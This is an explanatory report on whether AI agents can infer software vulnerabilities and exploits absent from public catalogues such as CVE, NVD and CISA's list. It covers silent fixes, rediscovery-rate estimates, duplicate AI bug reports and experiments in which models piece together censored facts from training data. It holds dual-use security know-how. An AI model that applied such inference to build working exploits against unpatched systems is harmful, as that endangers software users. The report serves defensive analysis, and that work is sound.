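# Software exploits missing from public catalogues: can AI agents infer them, and what can defenders do?

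## What vulnerability catalogues record and what they miss

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone could use to break its security. Since 1999, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list has assigned numbers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities so that software makers, customers and researchers know they are referring to the same flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database adds technical detail to CVE entries, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a shorter list of those that attackers have used. All three catalogues are incomplete, and none is a collection of attack methods.

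AI agents, meaning language models that run programs, read the results and continue over many steps, may be able to infer some of the exploits missing from public catalogues. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 50,000 sources, found that by October 2025 agents had discovered, confirmed and repaired vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. How many unlisted exploits agents can infer, and which defences would still work if they can infer many, depend a good deal on what "unlisted" means.

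### One flaw, from mistake to patch

Suppose a free program called Quillpost receives documents over an office network and prints them. Its author set aside 64 characters of memory for a document's name but forgot to check that the name fits. A longer name overwrites the data stored next to that space. The missing check is the vulnerability, whether or not anybody knows about it.

Ana, a security researcher, crashes Quillpost by sending it a document with a very long name. Her document is a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw is real without giving her control of anything. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw to gain something, in this case perhaps control of the print server. Turning the crash into an exploit can take much more work than finding the flaw did, because modern operating systems have defences against this kind of overflow, and some crashes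 never become exploits.

The flaw is a zero-day as long as Quillpost's maintainer doesn't know about it and so can't fix it. Once she learns of it, she writes a patch (a change to the code, here a single line that rejects long names) and releases a new version. The flaw is then an N-day on every machine that still runs the old one. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to the public and users installing it. For an open-source project, the gap can open before the release, since anyone can read the commit (the change as recorded in the project's public code history). If Ben finds the missing check without knowing of Ana's work, that is a rediscovery, and if he finds the same mistake in Quillpost's fax module, that is a variant.

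Some sources use these terms differently. *An Empirical Analysis of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Disclosed by the Zero Day Initiative* (Shet and Alsmadi, 2025) reserves "zero-day" for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them or has released a patch, which would exclude Ana's flaw if nobody had attacked Quillpost. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* uses "proof of concept" more broadly, for code that would allow exploitation, which is close to what this report calls an "exploit". Two sources that count "zero-days" or "proofs of concept" may therefore be counting different things.

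### What each record contains

Ana reports the flaw to the maintainer privately and agrees not to publish details until there is a fix or a deadline passes. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the wait before publication is called an embargo.

A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may issue numbers within a scope it has declared, then decides whether the flaw gets a number. These issuers include software companies, open-source projects, research groups and firms that run reward schemes for bug reports. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the issuer with the most fitting scope, often the maker of the product, has the first opportunity to assign a number. A flaw counts as a vulnerability under the rules only if someone can exploit it, with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The list leaves out some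 things that are useful to attackers by design. The rules advise issuers against giving numbers to attacks that overwhelm a service by sheer volume, to most attacks that need physical access, and to most tricks for getting past detection tools that are imperfect by nature. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *cve criteria*, the policy of one small issuer, also requires that the flaw be present in released software, not just a development version.

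A CVE entry starts out as reserved, meaning its number exists but its details are not yet public. To publish it, the issuer must include the number, the affected products, a description and at least one reference, according to the CVE Program's *Using Vulnogram with CVE Services* (2025) and CISA. For Quillpost, the description might read, "versions before 3.2 do not check the length of document names, which lets a remote user crash the program or possibly run code", and the reference would point to the release notes. Neither the entry nor the release notes would have to include Ana's crashing document or an exploit. If the entry turns out to be a mistake, the issuer marks it as rejected, and it stays on the list so that users know to ignore it.

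The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) takes in the published entry. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, has traditionally "enriched" each entry with a severity score from 0 to 10 and a list of the product versions affected. *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that security teams rely on the enriched data to automate their defences and decide what to repair first.

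If attackers then target Quillpost, the flaw may also enter CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA sets three conditions: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. Failed attempts count as attacks, including those against a honeypot (a decoy machine that defenders set up to observe attackers), but scanning for vulnerable machines, security research and published proofs of concept do not. US federal civilian agencies must fix listed flaws within set periods. Because of the first condition, an attacked flaw cannot appear in the catalogue until somebody assigns it a CVE number, which limits the catalogue's use for studying unlisted flaws.

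### The catalogues in 2026

Vulnerability disclosures in 2026 have far exceeded official expectations. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. In an audit that Help Net Security described in June, the US Department of Commerce's inspector general had projected a total above 60,000 for the whole year.

NVD had problems well before this. NIST let the contract for its enrichment analysts lapse in February 2024 and was not adequately staffed again until late November. According to the audit, the backlog of unprocessed entries grew from around 13,000 in 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. Some of the work was also unnecessary, because nearly 80% of submissions arrived with a severity score and NIST's analysts calculated another.

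On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry. NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up. *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists the three groups that now get priority: flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the US federal government uses, and flaws in "critical" software such as operating systems, web browsers and remote-access tools. NIST still adds all other new entries to the database but labels them "Lowest Priority". It moved backlogged entries with a database date before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the issuer has supplied one. NIST acknowledges that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and users can email NIST to request enrichment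 of a particular entry.

Quillpost, a small print program that no federal agency runs, would probably fall outside all three groups. Its entry would keep the issuer's description and product names but might never get NVD's list of affected versions. An office whose scanning tool depends on that list could miss a flaw that is public, numbered and patched. The missing list would hinder an attacker much less, because the entry still has the description and the link to the fix. An agent that can read code could work out the affected versions from the project's history.

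Curators of another catalogue, GitHub's database of advisories (security notices) for open-source packages, already do that kind of reconstruction routinely. When a report lacks a version range, they trace commits, change logs and release tags to establish one. They now use AI tools for the research, though a person still makes each decision. In May 2026 they published 1,560 reviewed advisories, more than five times the usual monthly number, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). Private vulnerability reports across GitHub had risen from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000, and a meaningful share of new advisories waited several weeks. The catalogues in 2026 therefore have problems with delay as well as coverage. Mascellino's *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (2026) reports that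 CISA responded in September with a framework for improving the quality of CVE data.

### Four kinds of gap

An unlisted vulnerability has no entry in a public catalogue. The term covers three different situations. In a fourth, the flaw is listed but an exploit for it is not. An agent has to infer something different in each of the four.

| Situation | What an outsider can see | What an agent would have to infer |
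| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has found the flaw | The code, or the running program | That a mistake exists, where it is, and that it matters for security |
| Someone keeps the flaw private, or it is under embargo | The same, perhaps with a reserved CVE number | The same |
| The flaw is visible in a commit, bug tracker or paper but has no entry | The change, the discussion or the paper | That it concerns security, and which versions it affects |
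| The flaw has an entry but no exploit is public | The entry, and usually the fix | The input that reaches the flaw, and the steps from there to control |

When an agent looks for undiscovered flaws, a proof of concept or a maintainer's confirmation can show that a flaw it reports is real, but no list exists to show which flaws it missed. Lbath and colleagues therefore rate agents by the share of their reports that prove correct.

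Private flaws pose the same technical problem to an outsider, but finding one undermines the embargo, which works only while nobody else makes the same discovery. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks of each other, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. Linux kernel maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug they found with a language model as already public. Lbath and colleagues, who recount both cases, also report that by early November 2026 the AI company Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to outside maintainers, of which 165 had led to fixes. It had sent another 1,871 after review by a security firm, of which 464 had led to fixes. Some of these reports may be mistaken or duplicates, but thousands of findings were still private and unfixed.

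The fix for an embargoed flaw can also reveal it. Li and Paxson matched 3,094 CVE entries to 4,080 commits in 682 open-source repositories, and found that developers had committed 70% of the security patches before public disclosure. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), which cites their work, looks for such fixes in open-source projects. Between the commit and the disclosure, an agent can find the flaw by recognising that a particular change, perhaps titled "tidy up name handling", repairs it, without searching the whole program.

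For a listed flaw, the agent can skip discovery and recognition and only has to turn the described mistake into a working attack. Sometimes other people do that work quickly. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026 the median time from a CVE record to the first public exploit code was 5 days. That figure includes only flaws with published exploit code, so it doesn't apply to entries that never get any.

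### Security fixes that never get a CVE

Of the four situations, public flaws without a catalogue entry are the easiest to measure, because anyone can inspect both the fix and the catalogue. But most of the available figures are old, and they are counts of different things.

*Open or Sneaky?* (Imtiaz and colleagues, 2021), a study of security releases of open-source packages, comes closest to directly measuring how many security fixes lack a CVE. About a quarter of the advisories in its data had none. The study found no evidence that maintainers treated these flaws differently from those with CVEs, which is a reason not to assume that a flaw without a CVE is harmless. The share among all security fixes of that period was probably higher, because an advisory exists only if somebody recognised the fix as a security fix. *PatchSeeker* (2025) cites earlier studies for the finding that a quarter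 of open-source projects fix security bugs without ever announcing the fix. The two figures are easy to confuse, but the second is a share of projects and does not translate into a share of fixes.

When the commit message for a security patch does not mention security, the omission is often deliberate, because developers do not want attackers to notice the flaw before users have updated. *Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020) searched the messages of known security patches for security-related terms. It found none in 15% of the patches for Wireshark, a network analysis program, in 37% of those for Linux, and in up to 99% of those for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

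Other vulnerabilities go unrecorded for more mundane reasons. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) categorized 250 bug bounty reports that had ended without a CVE. In 70%, nobody gave a reason. In 20%, someone noted that a fix already existed. In 13%, the reporter had requested a CVE and received no reply, and in about 10%, the flaw was said to pose little threat. Some reports fell into more than one category.

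Judgements that a flaw poses little threat can be badly wrong. *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009) describes a search through bug fixes with no known security consequences in one version of the Linux kernel. One fix, public for more than ten months without a CVE, repaired a flaw that let an attacker run code with administrator privileges. Vendors chose which fixes to distribute by their predicted security impact, so this one had not spread widely. Fedora 7, a version of Linux, reached the end of its support without it. The bug got its CVE number in January 2009, after the researchers reported what an attacker could do with it. They had searched by hand, and had deliberately chosen fixes that were nearly a year old to make the task harder.

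Linux also shows why the older figures may not hold in 2026. *The Sound of Silence* cites the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman as saying that only a small fraction of the kernel's security fixes received CVE entries, and that the fixes that did had been in the main code for an average of 100 days before they got a number. The kernel project now issues its own CVE numbers, and Lbath and colleagues count it among the six issuers that account for two thirds of the 2026 increase. The share of kernel security fixes without an entry has therefore almost certainly fallen. There is less reason to expect a change in the many small projects that have nobody to request a number.

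*Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits* (2025) describes a small test of how well gpt-oss-20b can match fixes to known flaws. This small OpenAI model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's controls. Given a CVE entry, a commit message and the code change, the model had to decide whether the commit was the fix for that entry. It recognised 72 of 100 true pairs and wrongly accepted 11 of 100 false ones. Some of the fixes it missed were silent fixes with vague messages. Finding unrecorded flaws in a project's history is harder, because an agent has no description of the flaw to match against and must also deal with commits unrelated to security, which far outnumber security fixes.

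### What different kinds of evidence can show

Statistical estimates can provide information about flaws that nobody has found or that someone keeps private. They rely on indirect evidence, such as how often two searchers find the same flaw, and their accuracy depends on correct assumptions about how similar the searchers are.

Controlled experiments can separate finding a flaw from exploiting one, because the experimenter knows the answer and decides how much of it to reveal. A test that gives the agent the CVE entry simulates the case of a listed flaw without a public exploit, while one that gives it only the code is closer to the search for undiscovered flaws. However, researchers usually build these tests from old, published flaws, which the model may have seen in training, and often choose flaws that are easy to reproduce.

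Searches of current software avoid most of that problem, since a flaw nobody had reported is unlikely to have been in the training data. But they don't reveal the miss rate, and often it is also unclear how many targets the agent tried to get its reported successes. It also matters who checked the results. Lbath and colleagues grade each result by whether it rests on the developer's own account, on details that others can check, or on confirmation by an independent party. On this scale, finding flaws is better documented than repairing them.

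Attack records cover attacks that somebody noticed. They are the only direct evidence of harm, but they reveal little about the role of AI because few of them identify the tool used. CVE entries have a similar limitation for the discovery of vulnerabilities. In each quarter of 2026, between 2.4% and 2.8% of entries credit an AI system as finder. This is a lower bound because most entries don't identify any tool.

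Defensive programmes count the flaws reported and the fixes shipped. Software that has received many fixes may be nearly free of flaws or may still contain thousands, so judging progress from these counts also requires independent evidence that the remaining flaws are getting harder to find. Evidence for protective measures such as safer programming languages is older and in places much stronger, but it concerns human attackers. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences and found no source that had tested any of them against an attacker using a language model.

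## Estimates of how many flaws remain unfound and how often two parties find the same one

Nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly, but the overlap between two searches gives some idea of how many there are. If two people search the same program separately and find mostly the same flaws, there are probably few others, but if their lists barely overlap, there are probably many. This method is called capture-recapture, after the way biologists estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and checking how many of the next catch carry a mark.

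### Capture-recapture

Suppose Ana and Ben move on from Quillpost to a much larger program. Ana finds 120 flaws. Ben, working independently, finds 80, of which 12 are also on Ana's list. Ana therefore found 12 of Ben's 80 flaws, or 15%. If Ben's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws in the program, Ana also found about 15% of the total, so the total is about 120 / 0.15 = 800. In general, if two independent searches find n1 and n2 flaws with m in common, the total is about

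n1 × n2 / m

Ana and Ben found 120 + 80 − 12 = 188 different flaws between them, which leaves about 612 unfound.

This estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on m, which is small. With 8 shared flaws instead of 12, the total would be 1,200, and with 16 it would be 600. A few mistakes in judging whether two reports describe the same flaw can change the estimate that much.

A bigger problem is that real searchers are rarely independent. Suppose the program really does have 800 flaws, 200 shallow and 600 deep. Ana finds 100 shallow flaws and 20 deep ones, and Ben finds 70 shallow and 10 deep. Their totals are still 120 and 80, but because both mostly find shallow flaws, they should have about 35 in common even if neither influences the other. The formula then gives a total of about 274, so they would conclude that about 110 flaws were left, when the real number is 635.

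Copies of one AI model are likely to be a more extreme case, since they share the same training and so presumably miss many of the same flaws. If two runs found 120 and 80 flaws with 70 in common, the formula would give a total of 137, or 7 still unfound. The total might be a reasonable estimate of how many flaws this model can find when run this way, but it provides almost no information about the flaws the model always misses.

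The estimate can also be too high. If Ana reads only the networking code and Ben reads only the graphics code, they will find no flaws in common and the estimate will be infinite. So a small overlap can mean that there are many flaws, or just that people look in different places.

### How often people found the same flaw before AI searches

The same overlap can also show how likely somebody else is to find a flaw within a given time if one party already knows about it. Coordinated disclosure and government policies of keeping flaws secret both work best when this rediscovery rate is low.

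The best-known figure comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. It used a private firm's data on 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. About 40% of the underlying flaws had since become public, including 4% that the firm disclosed itself. If the owner of such a stockpile reviewed it once a year and discarded whatever had become public, the median share discarded each year would be 5.76%. With a review every 90 days, the median would be 0.87% per review.

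The figure of 5.7% a year is at the low end of what RAND's own data suggest. Using a statistical method that allows for flaws still secret when the study ended, Ablon and Bogart estimated that exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before somebody else published the flaw. At a constant rate, that implies about 13.5% become public each year, more than twice the 5.7% figure. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than 1.51 years, which implies about 17% a year early on. The two estimates probably differ partly because the 5.7% figure is a median, which largely ignores the worst years, and partly because the lifetime estimate used only 127 exploits, leaving out those with an uncertain fate and those that had stopped working when the vendor happened to rewrite the code.

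Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, as putting the average closer to one year, far below even 6.9 years. If exploits expired at a constant rate, a one-year average would mean losing 63% of them each year, although an exploit's shelf life can end for reasons other than rediscovery.

Lbath and colleagues cite a third figure, 312 days, from Bilge and Dumitraş's 2012 study as the average time that zero-day attacks lasted before disclosure. It is easy to confuse with these lifetimes, but it doesn't measure how long a flaw stayed secret, because attackers may have known about the flaw well before they used it. The average also can't include attacks that nobody noticed.

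### The dispute over higher estimates

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records instead of a private stockpile. They counted how many serious flaws in four software projects had been reported by at least two parties. Their revised results, from October 2017, follow.

| Software | Period | Flaws | With a second finder | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
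| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is almost certainly too low. Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only Mehta.

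The first version of the study, in July 2017, gave higher rates, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15% to 20% within a year. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. They had relied on Chrome's "duplicate" labels, but many of these marked automatic reports from Google's testing system or repeated reports by the same person. They had also applied their rates to a guess at how many flaws the US National Security Agency (NSA) held. The original abstract by Herr and colleagues had used the result to suggest that rediscovery of secret government flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and Schneier withdrew this claim because the public doesn't know what kinds of flaws the agency keeps.

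Correcting the Chrome data didn't settle whether machine-found flaws should count. Google's testing system is a collection of fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes. Herr and colleagues excluded cases where the system found its own bug again, but counted cases where both it and an outsider found the bug, because attackers can run fuzzers too. Counting those cases seems right for estimating how long a flaw will stay secret. But it would be wrong to treat them as independent searches in a capture-recapture estimate, because different people's fuzzers often hit the same bugs.

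The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because RAND's lifetime data imply a rate of 13.5% to 17% a year. The studies also measure different things. RAND's exploits came from professionals who, Ablon and Bogart suggest, look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different techniques. Herr and colleagues could see only second reports that arrived before the fix became public, because people have little reason to report a flaw again after that. A project that takes longer to fix its flaws will therefore seem to have more rediscovery.

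The rediscovery rate also varies with the severity of the flaw. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that its rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws, 28.1% for the next level and 25.8% for the level below that. Earlier estimates were lower. Ozment found just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, and Finifter and colleagues found 4.6% for Chrome in 2013.

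Neither of the main studies could observe attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's figure, which measures how often a secret flaw becomes public, although the greater worry is that an adversary also knows about it.

### The chance that a flaw stays secret for 90 days

The deadline in coordinated disclosure is commonly 90 days. If the chance that somebody else finds it within a year is r, and this chance is spread evenly over the year, the chance within 90 days is

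1 − (1 − r)^(90/365)

The table also gives the chance for a wait of seven days.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Within 90 days | Within 7 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% | RAND's yearly median | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 13.5% | RAND's average life of 6.9 years | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | An assumption, for a world with many AI searchers | 16% | 1.3% |

If a company kept 1,000 flaws secret for 90 days, it should expect somebody else to find about 14 of them at the lowest rate, 5.7% a year, and about 157 at the highest, 50% a year. Keeping a flaw secret for a week at the highest rate is about as risky as keeping it secret for 90 days at the lowest.

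The calculated 1.4% is higher than the median of 0.87% that Ablon and Bogart measured directly for 90-day periods. This is not very surprising, since few or no exploits became public in many of those periods.

The assumption that second discoveries are spread evenly over time is more worrying. In Chrome, 6.9% of serious flaws had a second finder within one month and 10.2% within a year. An even spread of that 10.2% would give only 0.9% for the first month. Android shows the same pattern, with 13.9% after one month and 21.9% after a year. Some of this is an artefact, because many flaws were fixed during the year and a second report would not show up after the fix. But this doesn't explain the high first-month figures, which are already several times the 1.4% that RAND's rate gives for three months. One plausible explanation is that some flaws are much easier to find than others, so when one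 person has just found a flaw, other people looking at the same time are quite likely to be able to find it too.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the RAND or Herr studies for AI searches. The available evidence is testimony from people who receive vulnerability reports, mostly from spring 2026, and nearly all of it suggests that rediscovery has become much more common.

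The most useful number comes from Samba, a widely used file-sharing program. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion among open-source developers, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs had more than one report, while the invalid reports were all invalid in different ways. A third is about twice the 16% expected over 90 days at the assumed rate of 50% a year. However, the estimate is a developer's impression, and Bagnall didn't say how much time passed between the reports.

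In the same discussion, the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h) said that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. In *Documentation*, a thread on the kernel's mailing list, Tarreau (2026) counted about one duplicate a day in the previous week, with some bugs reported three times. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page says AI-found bugs should be treated as public because they surface with several researchers at once, "often on the same day".

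The simplest explanation for the duplicates is that people are running similar models on the same code. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, took this view when he complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", in a message quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. In the mailing-list thread, Kroah-Hartman raised another possibility, that AI companies feed users' results back into their models, so that one person's discovery leaks to other users. Tarreau's experience suggests that duplicates can occur without such a leak. He asked a model running on his own machine to look for a certain class of bug across the kernel's whole networking code, and without any hint it found one that had recently become public. This single case doesn't completely rule out that the model had seen the published bug, but it fits the simpler explanation.

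The number of people searching has also grown. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders credited in CVE entries from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025. People or organisations with no earlier credit received 70% of the 2026 credits. More searchers would mean more rediscovery even if their tools had stayed the same.

Some duplicates report flaws that were no longer secret. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable"* describes maintainers also pointing reporters to fixes merged weeks earlier. A model that reads an old copy of the code will report flaws that the current version no longer has, and such duplicates have no bearing on how long an embargo can last.

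ROI AI, a business that reports AI-found bugs, said in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and that nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. If each of twelve reports had a one-in-three chance of being a duplicate, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. This would be evidence that the Samba figure doesn't apply everywhere, but only if the maintainers had reviewed all twelve reports. They may not have, given the queues that projects had in May 2026.

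A yearly rate of 50% looks like a reasonable planning assumption, and may be too low, for flaws that a widely available model can find in popular open-source code. The rate is much harder to justify for flaws that take unusual expertise to find, or for software whose code isn't public. For the first group, Tarreau concludes that if one person's model found a bug, another person's model can find it too, and an attacker may already have done so.

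### Will the flaws run out?

Long before AI searches, security researchers disagreed about whether finding and fixing flaws makes software noticeably safer. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) doubted that it does. Fixing a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. If a program has a great many flaws, the defender is unlikely to have removed the one an attacker would have used, and an attacker who loses one flaw can find another. Attackers can also learn about the flaw from the published fix and exploit it on machines that haven't been updated. Fixing flaws would still make software safer in the long run if it used up the supply, but according to Lbath and colleagues' summary of his results, Rescorla found no clear depletion in mature software.

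Ozment's figure of just under 8% was partly a reply to Rescorla, since it suggested that other people find the same flaws often enough for fixing them to matter. A second reply was evidence that the supply of flaws can be depleted. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter found that the rate of discovery had declined in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited its code for years. However, OpenBSD is a favourable case. Ablon and Bogart, citing the same work, give its density as at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code.

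The debate later turned to whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. Dan Geer, a security researcher, argued in 2014 that they were sparse enough for the US government to buy up the market and have them fixed. Schneier thought they were plentiful. RAND's data couldn't settle the question, because a low rediscovery rate could result either from plentiful flaws or from a few that are very hard to find.

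AI searches have revived the disagreement over whether the supply of bugs can run out. According to Lbath and colleagues, some practitioners expect the surge of findings to end once AI systems have gone through the existing code, while others argue that fixing bugs one at a time never reaches an end. So far, the records show no sign that the supply is running out. The monthly number of new CVE entries rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Monthly counts of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as high from July to October as in 2025, although only 2% to 3% of entries outside the Linux kernel contain enough information to date the bug.

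These numbers are weaker evidence against depletion than they look. When many more people search for flaws, the total found goes up whether or not flaws are running out. A surge of very old bugs is also what we would expect early in clearing a finite backlog. To detect depletion, we would want to know whether each new flaw takes more effort to find with the same tools.

A program can contain only a finite number of bugs, as a participant in Tarreau's thread pointed out, but developers keep adding code, and some fixes fail. Lbath and colleagues cite Li and Paxson's finding that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw. Suppose a project introduces 100 new flaws a year, and its searchers find and fix a quarter of the existing ones each year. The number of flaws will settle at around 400, because a quarter of 400 equals the 100 new ones. If AI lets the searchers find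 and fix half of the flaws each year, the number drops to 200. If the project also starts introducing flaws twice as fast, it goes back to 400. In this simple model, better searching makes software safer but never free of flaws, and how much safer depends on how quickly the project introduces new ones.

The model treats all flaws as equally easy to find, which the duplicate reports suggest is badly wrong. A more realistic prediction is that the flaws current AI models can find will become scarce first, in projects that can keep up with the fixes, and that a better AI model will then find another batch. Rising numbers of duplicates could mean that the first set of flaws is running out, but they could also occur if many flaws remain and many people are searching with the same tools.

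The duplicates weaken Rescorla's argument, even if flaws are plentiful. He doubted that defenders would fix the same flaws that attackers would find. If both sides search with similar models, they will often find the same flaws, so each fix is more likely to prevent an attack. But a fix only helps if it reaches users before an attacker's model finds the flaw, and the overlap leaves less time for that.

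## Experiments on whether models can piece together withheld knowledge

When two people's models find the same flaw, both models' training data may have described it, or each model may have inferred it from facts that nobody had put together. Removing text from the training data should do much more to stop models from recalling a flaw than to stop them from inferring it. Information scientists were studying this kind of inference decades before language models existed.

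### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist who had done no medical experiments, proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disease, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a search tool that builds on his ideas, describes how he found the connection. A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff. Swanson then searched papers on blood that didn't mention Raynaud's, and learned that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that patients' platelets tend to clump together, and that fish oil reduces this too.

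In general, one set of papers links A (fish oil) to B (blood viscosity), another links B to C (Raynaud's), and no paper links A to C. Swanson called such unstated connections "undiscovered public knowledge", and the search for them is now called literature-based discovery.

A chain like this is only a hypothesis. Fish oil might change the blood too little to matter, or viscous blood might be a side effect of the disease rather than a cause. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, says that Swanson's method still requires independent tests such as clinical trials, and reports that clinical researchers later confirmed much of his work. There are also a great many chains. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked concepts with a possible unstated link to Raynaud's by how many intermediate concepts they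 shared with it, and fish oil came 1,025th. Swanson did better because he judged which links were worth following.

The same kind of inference can point to an unlisted vulnerability. Suppose Quillpost's manual says that it passes document names to a certain font library, and an old bug report says that the library mishandles some rare characters. Together they suggest a flaw in Quillpost that neither document mentions. But Quillpost might remove those characters first, and running it would show whether it does.

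### The unknown city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could recover a censored fact from hints scattered across many training documents. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which means they trained the finished models further on new text.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers gave five cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents, each containing the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 km away. For example, a document might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which places City 50337 somewhere on a very large circle. A second exact distance would usually narrow this to two points, and a third would determine which was correct. The distances were slightly noisy, so locating a city would take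 more than three in practice, and no single document was enough to identify one.

Finally, they asked the model what City 50337 was. The prompt contained none of the training documents, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also take the further step of picking a typical food of the city from a list, giving the right answer a probability of 57% even though the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries.

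The other four tasks had the same structure.

| Task | What each training document showed | What the model had to infer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | A distance or direction from a coded city | Which city it was | GPT-3.5 named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | Flips of a coded coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but answers differed detectably between 70% and 80% coins |
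| Functions | An input and output of a coded function | The function's rule | GPT-3.5 stated most simple rules but struggled with ones that both multiply and add |
| Mixture of Functions | Inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity Learning | Whether the sum of several hidden values was odd or even | Each value, 0 or 1 | GPT-3.5 gave the right values a probability of 80% |

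GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, which suggests that the ability grows with scale, although the two models may differ in other ways. GPT-3.5 did much worse as the problems became more complex. It beat the baseline by 20 percentage points when it had to add or subtract two inferred functions, but by only 6 points when it had to apply one to the result of the other. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to show this ability in situations that matter for safety, because those situations require much more complex inferences.

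The training data also made the task unrealistically easy. Each city had about 5,000 documents, all using the same code name. The evidence for an unlisted flaw might be three documents that use different words for the same thing, among millions of unrelated ones. But real training data are more varied, which Treutlein and colleagues thought might help.

### Replications and harder tests

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated some of the tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model. The model almost completely failed to identify the functions and cities when they trained all of its layers, but it did well on a function and had some success with cities when they trained only one.

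They also found that the training had often simply added a fixed push towards some concept to the model's internal activity. They hypothesize that the model already has the concept, and training only connects the new label to it. If so, the model in the city experiment identified Paris, which it already knew well, and did not have to form a new idea. A model does not already know about an undiscovered flaw in Quillpost, but it does know what a missing length check is, and many new flaws are instances of familiar mistakes.

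Models also make false connections in the same way as true ones. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained five open models on pairs of facts about fictitious people. Some pairs had a real connection, such as living in Paris and speaking French, while others were arbitrary, such as living in a certain country and using a certain programming language. After only four examples of each pairing, the models applied both kinds to new people. Among ten candidates, they ranked the real implication first almost every time. In 17 of 20 tests with arbitrary pairings, the "implied" answer ranked third or better on average. A model that infers many flaws this way will therefore produce many false reports unless something checks them.

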